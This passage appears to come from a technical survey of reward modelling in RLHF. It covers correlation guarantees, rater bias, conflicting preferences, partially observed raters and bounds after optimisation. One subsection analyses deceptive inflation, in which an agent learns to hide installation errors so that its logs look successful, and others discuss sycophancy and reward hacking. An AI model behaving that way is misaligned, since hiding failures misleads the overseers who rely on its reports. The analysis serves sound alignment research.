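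The rest is the argument for ratings again. After subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards, their mean squared error is exactly the within-prompt variance of $e$. Dividing by $\sigma_w^2$ gives the $\varepsilon$ of the earlier proof, so

$$r_{\text{within}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-\frac{\mathcal E}{\kappa_D\,\sigma_w^2}}$$

whenever the fraction is below 1.

### How large reward gaps weaken the guarantee

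The constant $1/\kappa_D$ grows roughly like $e^D$. The next table shows how small the excess loss must be to guarantee a within-prompt correlation of 0.9, if the true reward has a within-prompt standard deviation of 1.

| Largest gap $D$ | How often the better response wins at that gap | $1/\kappa_D$ | Excess loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 0.0034 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 0.00047 |
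| 8 | 99.97% | 2,983 | 0.000064 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 0.0000086 |

The reason is that once one response is clearly better, a larger gap hardly changes labellers' choices. If the true gap is 0 and the model predicts 2, the excess loss is 0.43. If the true gap is 8 and the model predicts 6, the error is still 2, but the excess loss is 0.0015, about 300 times smaller. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every pair as if it had the largest possible gap, but comparisons do contain little information about the size of a large gap.

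In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the same kind of factor, $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ lies between the true and predicted probabilities of a choice. They conclude that developers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. They assume that probabilities near 0 or 1 are rare, rather than setting a strict limit on the reward gap.

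They also prove that the excess loss shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, for a neural network that scores a fixed embedding (a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response). Up to logarithmic factors, their bound falls in proportion to

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding, $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $\alpha$ measures how rare extreme probabilities are. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 4,096 dimensions for Mistral 7B and other models of that size. With $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=1$, halving the bound would then take about $2^{1025}$ times as many comparisons. As with ratings, the theory shows that learning is possible in principle but can't certify a real reward model.

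Sun and colleagues summarise their result as convergence to the true reward "up to an additive constant". This is correct for the reward differences their data cover, but if the data compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts.

### Checking the assumptions

Developers cannot measure the excess loss directly from held-out comparisons, because even the true reward has a positive loss when labellers are inconsistent. The agreement rate between labellers only partly determines this minimum loss. For InstructGPT, training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The minimum would be 0.45 if every pair were equally uncertain, but 0.38 if labellers always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. The difference between these figures is about 20 times the largest excess loss in the table. Collecting many labels for each pair would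 narrow the range. Comparing two reward models is easier, because the minimum is the same for both and cancels when developers subtract one model's loss from the other's on the same pairs.

The sampling assumption fails if a developer chooses which pairs to label. For example, if labellers only compare the best and worst of ten sampled responses, the loss doesn't limit the errors for the middle eight. Ranking several independent samples satisfies the assumption, because any two of them are independent draws. But the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses share responses, so they contain less information than 36 comparisons of separate pairs.

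A developer can enforce a limit on the learned reward by clipping its scores. Without a limit, the reward model could give a rare good response an enormous score while barely increasing its log loss, because it would still predict the right choice. The limit on the true reward is an assumption about the world, and it is doubtful when some responses are catastrophic.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is the strongest of the five. Sun and colleagues break it into parts. Each response has a fixed true reward. An annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and responses. If the difference followed a normal distribution, the choices would fit the Thurstone model instead.

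A standard logistic distribution also fixes the amount of noise. If annotators are uniformly more or less consistent than this, the learned reward is the true reward rescaled, and the correlation doesn't change. If consistency varies by prompt, so does the scale of the learned reward. For example, if annotators are three times as sensitive to reward differences on half the prompts, and the true reward varies equally on all prompts, perfect learning gives a within-prompt correlation of 0.89. A bias toward one kind of response is more serious, because the model learns it as part of the reward.

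### Why the within-prompt correlation is enough for single-turn RLHF

In single-turn RLHF, the policy doesn't choose its prompts. The improvement of a policy $\pi$ over the base policy, measured by a learned reward with prompt constants added, is

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big)\big(\tilde R(x,y)+c(x)\big)\Big].$$

For each prompt, both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so the differences in probability sum to zero and $c(x)$ drops out. The constants therefore can't affect which policy is best or whether it beats the base policy, and hackability in Definition 4.2 depends only on these two things.

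The same holds with a KL penalty. Zhao derives the policy that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, where $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes this factor.

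So the learned reward in the example is a perfect training signal despite its pooled correlation of −0.85. A policy that maximises it always gives the better answer and scores 0.5 higher than the base policy under both rewards. The prompt-only proxy has a pooled correlation of 0.89, but it gives all policies the same expected reward and so provides no training signal. For single-turn RLHF, a positive pooled correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful reward model.

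The natural fix is to subtract each prompt's average from the rewards before applying Definition 4.1, so that the definition uses the within-prompt correlation. These centred rewards are still reward functions, so the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove for correlated proxies also applies to them.

Centring can also make the guarantee stronger. To show the guarantee's limits, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but the guarantee can't certify any improvement. In one version, prompt 1 comes up two thirds of the time, and the base policy chooses evenly between two answers with true rewards of 1 and −1 and proxy rewards of 1 and 0. For prompt 2, the base policy gives only one answer, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. The pooled correlation is 0.5, and it falls below 1 only because of the proxy's score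 for prompt 2, which no policy could act on. The within-prompt correlation is 1, because the proxy orders the two answers to prompt 1 correctly and nothing else varies within a prompt. With centred rewards, the guarantee therefore certifies the full improvement from always giving the better answer.

This argument can fail in conversations and other tasks with several steps, because earlier actions affect which situations the policy faces later. If the reward model scores each step, a constant that depends on the situation no longer cancels, and a policy can raise its score by steering towards situations with high constants. Laidlaw and colleagues expect RLHF to move towards such settings as developers train agents on longer interactions. If labellers instead compare whole conversations that start from the same prompt, and the reward model gives each conversation a single score, the constant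 depends only on that prompt and still cancels.

### Ranking accuracy is not correlation

Perfect ranking accuracy does imply a positive within-prompt correlation. For two independent responses to a prompt, the covariance of the two rewards is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R\mid x)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))(\tilde R(x,y_1)-\tilde R(x,y_2))\,\big|\,x\big].$$

If both rewards always order the responses the same way, no product in this average is negative, and the average is positive as long as some responses differ.

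However, the correlation may be small. Suppose the base policy gives ten responses to a prompt with equal probability. Nine are almost equally good and one is terrible. The reward model ranks all ten correctly, but gives nearly the same low score to every response except the best, which gets a high score. The correlation is then about 0.11, the lowest possible when ten equally likely responses are ranked correctly.

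If the accuracy is high but not perfect, even the sign of the correlation is uncertain. Suppose the ten responses have true rewards from 1 to 10, and the reward model scores the nine best correctly but gives the worst a score of 1,000. It ranks the nine pairs that include the worst response incorrectly and the other 36 correctly, so its accuracy is 80%, but the correlation is −0.52. Any score above 19.3 for the worst response makes the correlation negative.

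Even allowing for noisy labels, a reward model with an accuracy like InstructGPT's 72.4% could still make an error of this kind. Anyone who sampled all ten responses and kept the highest-scoring one would then get the worst response every time.

Log loss detects the problem much better, because it penalises confident mistakes. If the worst response has a score of 20 and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average loss over the 45 pairs is about 2.8, four times the loss from predicting 50% for every pair.

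Sun and colleagues defend accuracy as a goal, arguing that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. In their simulations, they judged each reward model by the response it picked out of 500. Ordinary classifiers trained to predict whether a response would win generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

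Their argument holds for picking the top response if the reward model ranks all responses correctly. It is weaker for training with a KL penalty, where the size of each reward gap determines how far the probabilities shift. Noisy labels also make it hard to show that a ranking is nearly perfect. Their theorem that agreement with labels implies agreement with the true order applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the labels. In one of their examples, with normally distributed rewards, annotators label only 67.5% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect reward model would fall well short of 85%.

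### Comparing responses to different prompts

Some uses of a reward model, such as filtering a dataset with a single threshold, need scores that are comparable across prompts. One way to get them is to ask annotators which of two responses to different prompts is better. The loss then contains $R(x_1,y_1)-R(x_2,y_2)$, so a constant added to the reward cancels only if it is the same for all prompts.

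If both prompt-response pairs are independent draws from the base policy's distribution, the earlier derivation applies with total variances in place of within-prompt variances. A small excess loss then guarantees the high pooled correlation that Definition 4.1 requires. In the example, the better answer to prompt A has a learned reward 11 higher than the worse answer to prompt B, but a true reward 1 lower. The expected loss on this comparison is about 8, so a few such labels would reveal that the learned prompt levels are wrong.

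Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt comparisons also improve the labels. Under fairly general conditions, responses to different prompts differ more in reward on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes the better one easier to recognise. In their normally distributed example, if average reward varies as much across prompts as reward does within a prompt, the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. But larger gaps also worsen the constant in the bound, and they also recommend comparing responses that are close in reward. Such comparisons are harder to label correctly but more informative about the size of a difference.

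Their experiments used six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. With 40,000 simulated labels, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons, even though the test only required choosing among responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best response with the worst.

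However, the annotators in these experiments were existing reward models, which assign a number to any response to any prompt. People may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than a chess analysis. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that cross-prompt labels make sense if people judge all responses by a single scalar reward. It gives the example of changing one word in a prompt without changing its meaning, in which case responses to both versions should be comparable. If the reward changes abruptly from one prompt to another, knowledge from one may not transfer to the other. The experiments assume a single scalar reward by construction, so they don't test whether human judgements are consistent enough across prompts.

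Ratings can also provide prompt levels. *WildReward* (2026) trains on an ordered scale shared by all prompts, partly so that one threshold can filter out bad responses for any prompt. *Poolwise* tested the effect of these levels by training otherwise identical models with and without the squared-error term for each prompt's average rating. Without that term, a model learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, as it would from comparisons. At the larger of two model sizes, the model trained without the term ordered slightly more same-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the 30% of responses it scored highest across all prompts were 0.12 points less helpful on average.

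## Models of labels that differ from the true reward

A reward model that generalises perfectly learns whatever its labels measure. If the labels differ systematically from the true reward, neither more data nor a test on held-out labels will reveal the error. Whether the learned reward still correlates positively with the true reward then depends on the kind of error the raters make.

### Ratings with a systematic bias

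Suppose a rating is $Y=R+b+\eta$, where $\eta$ is unbiased noise as before and $b$ is the average error that raters make on a given output. Given unlimited ratings and a flexible enough model, least squares then learns $R+b$ instead of $R$. The covariance of $R$ with $R+b$ is $\sigma_R^2+\mathrm{Cov}(R,b)$, so the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_R^2+\mathrm{Cov}(R,b)}{\sigma_R\,\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_b^2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,b)}} .$$

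The denominator is positive, so $r$ is negative exactly when $\mathrm{Cov}(R,b)<-\sigma_R^2$. Equivalently, the best-fitting line in a plot of bias against true reward has a slope below −1. In that case, raters overrate bad responses so much that worse responses tend to get higher ratings.

A bias that is the same for every output has no effect. Otherwise, the damage depends on how much the bias varies and whether it is related to quality.

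| Standard deviation of the bias, relative to the true reward's | $r$ if bias and true reward are uncorrelated | Lowest possible $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −1 |

The sign can flip only if the bias varies more than the true reward does. The same formula holds for comparisons, with within-prompt variances and covariance, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model but perceive $R+b$ instead of $R$.

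*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one such bias, a preference for responses that endorse a false belief in the prompt. It averages the log-odds that raters choose an endorsing response over a correcting one, across all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when this average is positive. Raters can prefer endorsement on most pairs without making the average positive. For example, if they choose the endorsing response 60% of the time on nine pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and the learned reward slightly favours correction.

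Shapira and colleagues also show that, under weak optimisation with a KL penalty, the average of any property of the responses changes in proportion to that property's within-prompt covariance with the learned reward, measured on the base policy. If we take the true reward as the property, weak optimisation lowers it exactly when the within-prompt $\mathrm{Cov}(R,b)$ is below the within-prompt $-\mathrm{Var}(R)$.

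A learned reward can correlate positively with the true reward overall and still reverse the order of answers on some prompts. Suppose every prompt has two equally likely answers, worth 0 and 1, and the learned reward reverses their order on 35% of prompts. Shapira and colleagues found a similar rate on prompts with a planted misconception, where public reward models favoured endorsing the misconception roughly 30–40% of the time. If the learned gaps are all the same size, the within-prompt correlation is 0.3. Fully optimising the learned reward raises the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.65, so this is not reward hacking under Definition 4.2, but on the affected prompts the average falls from 0.5 to 0.

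### Raters who want different things

Raters can each report their own preferences accurately and still produce labels that mislead a reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of a response $a$ is its average chance of winning against the available responses:

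$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal A}p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $c$. (A response counts as winning half the time against itself.)

The reason is visible in the condition for a minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss. Without regularisation, setting the derivative with respect to each learned score $\hat u(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c\ne a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_{c\ne a}p(a,c).$$

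The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ over one round of comparisons, and the right side is the actual number. One score per response usually can't reproduce the result of every pairing, but it reproduces each response's total wins. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda counts.

With only two responses, Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters value response A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If each rater picks the response they value more, 60% of the labels favour A, and the model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But the average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B, so the within-prompt correlation between the learned reward and average utility is −1. If the base policy gives each response half the time, optimising the learned reward lowers the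 average utility from 2.3 to 0.6.

The example depends on raters being consistent. If each rater instead follows the Bradley-Terry model, those who slightly prefer A often choose B by mistake, while those who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. A then wins only 44% of the labels, and the reward model correctly ranks B above A. Random mistakes therefore give some information about preference strength, but only when preferences are weak enough to produce mistakes. If the majority valued A at 5, A would win 59.6% of the labels even though B's average value would still be higher, at 4 against 3.

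Preferring A is a failure only if average utility is the true reward. A is the right choice for a designer who wants the response most people prefer. Averaging also assumes that one rater's 10 and another's 1 are on the same scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend averaging rewards across people. Choices determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining the groups' rewards shouldn't depend on those constants. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards meet this requirement. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group doesn't meet it, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off. Giving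 each person equal weight is then the natural choice.

A separate problem with Borda count is that it depends on which other responses the raters happened to see. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common groups value response 1 at 6 and 3, response 2 at 1 and 9, and response 3 at 4 and 4. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, and the other two are equally common, the learned reward ranks response 2 first. If response 3's share rises to 4%, response 1 comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Using Borda count as the true reward would therefore make the target depend on the base policy.

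Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must generalise across prompts, which makes it harder to identify the rule they implicitly follow.

Hidden context affects real reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The models' input did not include which criterion the raters had used. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the model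 trained on both kinds of label and 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that the labels conflict. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of this distribution, a pessimistic estimate, cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% for one version of the model without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness.

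### Recovering the average from pooled labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the example with responses A and B, if the minority valued B at 1 instead of 10, B's average utility would be 0.4, below A's 0.6. Consistent raters would give the same labels in both cases, so no method could determine from those labels which response has the higher average.

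Raters who make Bradley-Terry mistakes reveal more, but not enough. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put utilities between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ measure how consistent raters are. If each rater makes one comparison, every method has some population for which the best achievable average utility exceeds the method's own by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} .$$

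With $\beta=5$, a rater facing the largest possible gap picks the better response 99.3% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its worst-case factor grows exponentially in $\beta$ when KL divergence is limited. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so a typical group of raters may cause a smaller loss.

Better data can solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least squares on ratings converges to average utility if raters report their utilities on a common scale that is wide enough for their strongest preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for ternary comparisons instead of binary ones.

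Another option is to record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a rater accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. Raters reach the threshold sooner when their preferences are stronger. If all raters share the same threshold, choices and response times together determine the average utility, even when raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. The method worked on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. It may work less well for judgements of text. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time was only a weak signal of preference strength in its dataset, and that agreement between annotators was more reliable.

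### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters also make mistakes because they don't see everything the AI system did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The rater compares two observations by their expected rewards under these beliefs, with Bradley-Terry noise. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data learns how good the events look to the rater.

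One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The rewards below are illustrative. If the log contains no messages about the installation, the rater believes there is a 10% chance that the agent failed and hid the error, and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software.

| Event | True reward | Log | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 6 | Success message | 6 |
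| Installation fails, error shown | −5 | Error message | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −9 | Silent | −0.9 |
| No attempt | 0 | Silent | −0.9 |

Suppose the base policy always attempts the installation, half of its attempts fail, and it hides half of the errors. The correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.86. But the policy that maximises the learned reward hides every error, which lowers the average true reward from −0.5 to −1.5. If the base policy hides only 1% of its errors, the correlation rises to 0.99, but the average true reward falls by more, from about 0.5 to −1.5.

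The correlation is high because both rewards score success above failure, and in this example the agent doesn't control whether the installation succeeds. If we treat whether the installation will fail as part of the prompt, the within-prompt correlation is −1. A more suspicious rater would prevent the problem, because a silent log looks worse than an error message once the rater's probability that it conceals a failure exceeds 5/9.

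Lang and colleagues prove that failures of this kind take at least one of two forms. A policy's average learned reward equals its average true reward, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate the true reward, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. Suppose one policy is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true reward, and another is optimal for the true reward but not for the learned reward. The first has a higher learned reward and a lower true reward than the second, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. They call the extra overestimation deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example.

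Overjustification occurs when a policy reduces the rater's underestimation of its reward but lowers the true reward. In one example, an agent produces long logs that the user dislikes, because the user would otherwise doubt that it had done the work. Neither failure requires any intent to deceive. The theorem requires deterministic observations and treats the rater's beliefs as fixed while the policy changes. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would judge its average reward correctly.

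A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes work backwards to the true reward. In the installation example, suppose another kind of log shows clearly that the agent never tried, and raters value that log at 0. If raters believe a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, its learned value of −0.9 is 10% of the value of a hidden failure, which must be −9.

In general, the feedback leaves open any change to the rewards that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues write the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf B$, and use $\Gamma$ for the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states into the total for a sequence. Up to a constant, the feedback determines the true totals exactly when

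$$\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}.$$

The condition requires that any change to the rewards of states that alters the totals be visible to the rater. It holds in the example with long logs. It fails in Lang and colleagues' version of the installation example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The feedback then determines only an average of the values of these two outcomes. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

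They also prove that, when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But the error in the reward can still be considerably larger than the error in the beliefs. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 5%, a silent log has a learned value of −0.45. A developer who assumes the rater's estimate is 10% will infer a reward of −4.5 for a hidden failure, which is better than the −5 for a visible one, so the agent will again learn to hide failures.

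Specifying a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether a proof is correct. They show that a developer who doesn't know the true belief model can use a more general one if it can represent every combination of rewards and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback still determines the rewards within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

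### When the correlation stays positive

In defense of the argument by Laidlaw and colleagues, Definition 4.1 requires only a positive correlation, and mild or independent errors in ratings don't change the sign. Any bias in the ratings leaves $r$ positive if it is uncorrelated with the true reward or varies less than the true reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons. If hidden context adds an independent error to each response's average utility, and the errors all follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution, the learned reward ranks responses by average utility, which implies a positive within-prompt correlation. Unanimity also helps, because a response that every rater prefers to another does at least as well against any third response and so has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses results of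 this kind to study a safety penalty that all raters share.

Differences in taste violate the independence assumption. In the example with responses A and B, the raters who value A less than average value B more than average, and their valuations of B vary ten times as much as their valuations of A. Errors can also be shared across labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the usual assumption that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, and proposes that labels may shift with the rater's state, which datasets rarely record.

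Some labels may not reflect a preference at all, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. This is harmless if raters without a preference choose at random. When 30% of labels are random, a response that would have won 90% of comparisons wins 78%, and the preferred response in a pair still wins more often. But if those raters tend to choose the longer response, the reward model learns a bias towards length.

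Whether a bias is mild also depends on the base policy. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus a bias that has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.7 with the true reward, as it might if raters reward confident mistakes. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the learned reward's correlation with it is 0.88. If supervised fine-tuning has narrowed the true reward's standard deviation to 0.3, and the bias keeps the same standard deviation and correlation with the true reward, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward is −0.14.

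Developers could check the sign of $r$ by having a small sample of the base policy's responses rated again by people with more time, expertise or access to what the AI system did. If the errors in these careful ratings are unrelated to both the true reward and the ordinary ratings, the covariance between the two sets of ratings estimates $\sigma_R^2+\mathrm{Cov}(R,b)$, which has the same sign as $r$. Subtracting each prompt's average from each set first gives the sign of the within-prompt correlation.

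## What a given correlation guarantees after optimisation

Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of $r = 0.8$ with the true reward on the base policy's outputs. Once a developer optimises against it, the new policy writes different outputs, or the same outputs in different proportions, and the correlation on those may be much lower. The true reward the developer can still count on depends on $r$, how much the reward model's score has risen, and how far the policy has moved from the base policy.

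### The lower bound on true reward

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues combines these three quantities. For any policy $\pi$ that only produces outputs the base policy could also produce,

$$g\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(a-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the gain in average true reward over the base policy, divided by $\sigma_R$, and $a$ is the gain in average proxy reward, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Both gains are therefore in standard deviations under the base policy. The square root is a penalty that depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two policies,

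$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

The fraction is the new policy's probability of producing an output divided by the old policy's. The divergence is the average of this fraction over the new policy's outputs, minus 1, so it is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

For the proof, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards after subtracting their base-policy averages and dividing by their base-policy standard deviations. Under the base policy, both have variance 1, and the average of $Z\tilde Z$ is $r$. The difference $f=\tilde Z-rZ$ has mean 0 and variance $1-2r^2+r^2=1-r^2$.

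The new policy can still have a high average $f$ if it favours outputs where $f$ is large. Because $f$ averages zero under the base policy, its new average comes entirely from the changes in probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it:

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}[f]=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big)f\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}[f^2]}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

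The left side is the proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain. Rearranging and dividing by $r$ gives the theorem.

The factor $1/r$ makes it look as if a weaker correlation gives a better guarantee. It doesn't, because the same inequality also limits the proxy gain itself to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guaranteed gain therefore can't exceed

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

which is Lemma A.2. The fraction is 0.15 for $r=0.3$, 0.27 for $r=0.5$, 0.50 for $r=0.8$ and 0.72 for $r=0.95$, so a stronger correlation allows a larger guarantee for the same amount of movement.

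### Outputs that are rare under the base policy

The theorem requires the new policy to produce only outputs to which the base policy gives nonzero probability (the base policy's support). The correlation contains no information about either reward outside this support. If the new policy produced outputs there, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

A language model gives some probability to almost every string, so the requirement usually holds. But a rare output causes nearly the same problem as an impossible one. If the new policy always gives a response that the base policy gives once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is 999. With $r=0.8$, the penalty is $0.6\times\sqrt{999}\approx19$, so the proxy reward must rise by more than about 19 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

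The usual penalty in RLHF, the KL divergence, is much more lenient than the chi-squared divergence. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the chi-squared average. By Jensen's inequality, the chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, so a policy at a KL divergence of 10 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. Even when the KL divergence is small, the chi-squared divergence can be huge if the policy occasionally gives a response that was extremely rare before optimisation.

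For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In single-turn RLHF, the chi-squared divergence is the divergence between the two response distributions, averaged over prompts. In tasks with several steps, it has to cover the situations the policy reaches as well as its actions, because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a very broad class of penalties on changes in action probabilities alone can't guarantee an improvement in these tasks.

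### A real improvement that the bound misses

The bound can fail to guarantee improvement for any policy, even when improvement is possible. By Lemma A.3, for any $r$ between 0 and 1 there is a setting where some policy within the support beats the base policy under both rewards, yet no policy has a positive guarantee.

The two-prompt example from the discussion of preference comparisons is one such setting, with $r=0.5$. The two answers to prompt 1 have true rewards of 1 and −1 and proxy rewards of 1 and 0, and the only answer to prompt 2 has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. Always giving the better answer to prompt 1 raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. The divergence is 2/3, so the penalty is 0.71, and the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.60 standard deviations.

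A better proof wouldn't help, because a different true reward could have the same correlation with the proxy. Suppose the true reward were 0 for the answer to prompt 1 that the proxy prefers, 1 for the other answer to prompt 1, and −1 for the answer to prompt 2. The correlation would still be 0.5, but the same change of policy would lower the true reward by 0.41 standard deviations. Someone who knows only the proxy, the base policy and $r$ can't tell which of the two cases applies.

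Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards removes the problem in this example, and it does so generally in single-turn RLHF. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ now be the centred rewards, divided by their standard deviations, and let $r$ be the within-prompt correlation. Consider a policy that adjusts the probability of each response in proportion to its score:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\big(1+c\,\tilde Z(x,y)\big).$$

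The probabilities still sum to 1, because $\tilde Z$ averages zero for each prompt, and they stay non-negative if scores have a lower limit and $c$ is small enough. The proxy gain is $c$, and so is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guarantee is therefore $c$ times the fraction in Lemma A.2, which is positive for any positive $r$. The true gain is

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\big[(1+c\tilde Z)\,Z\big]=c\,r,$$

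exactly $r$ times the proxy gain, whatever the shape of the two distributions.

Optimisation this mild improves on the base policy whenever the within-prompt correlation is positive. But the limit on $c$ is fairly tight. If the lowest score is 2 standard deviations below its prompt's average, $c$ can be at most 0.5, and with $r=0.8$ the true reward rises by at most 0.4 standard deviations. A larger gain requires favouring high scores more steeply, and then the correlation no longer determines the result.

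### Best-of-N sampling on one prompt

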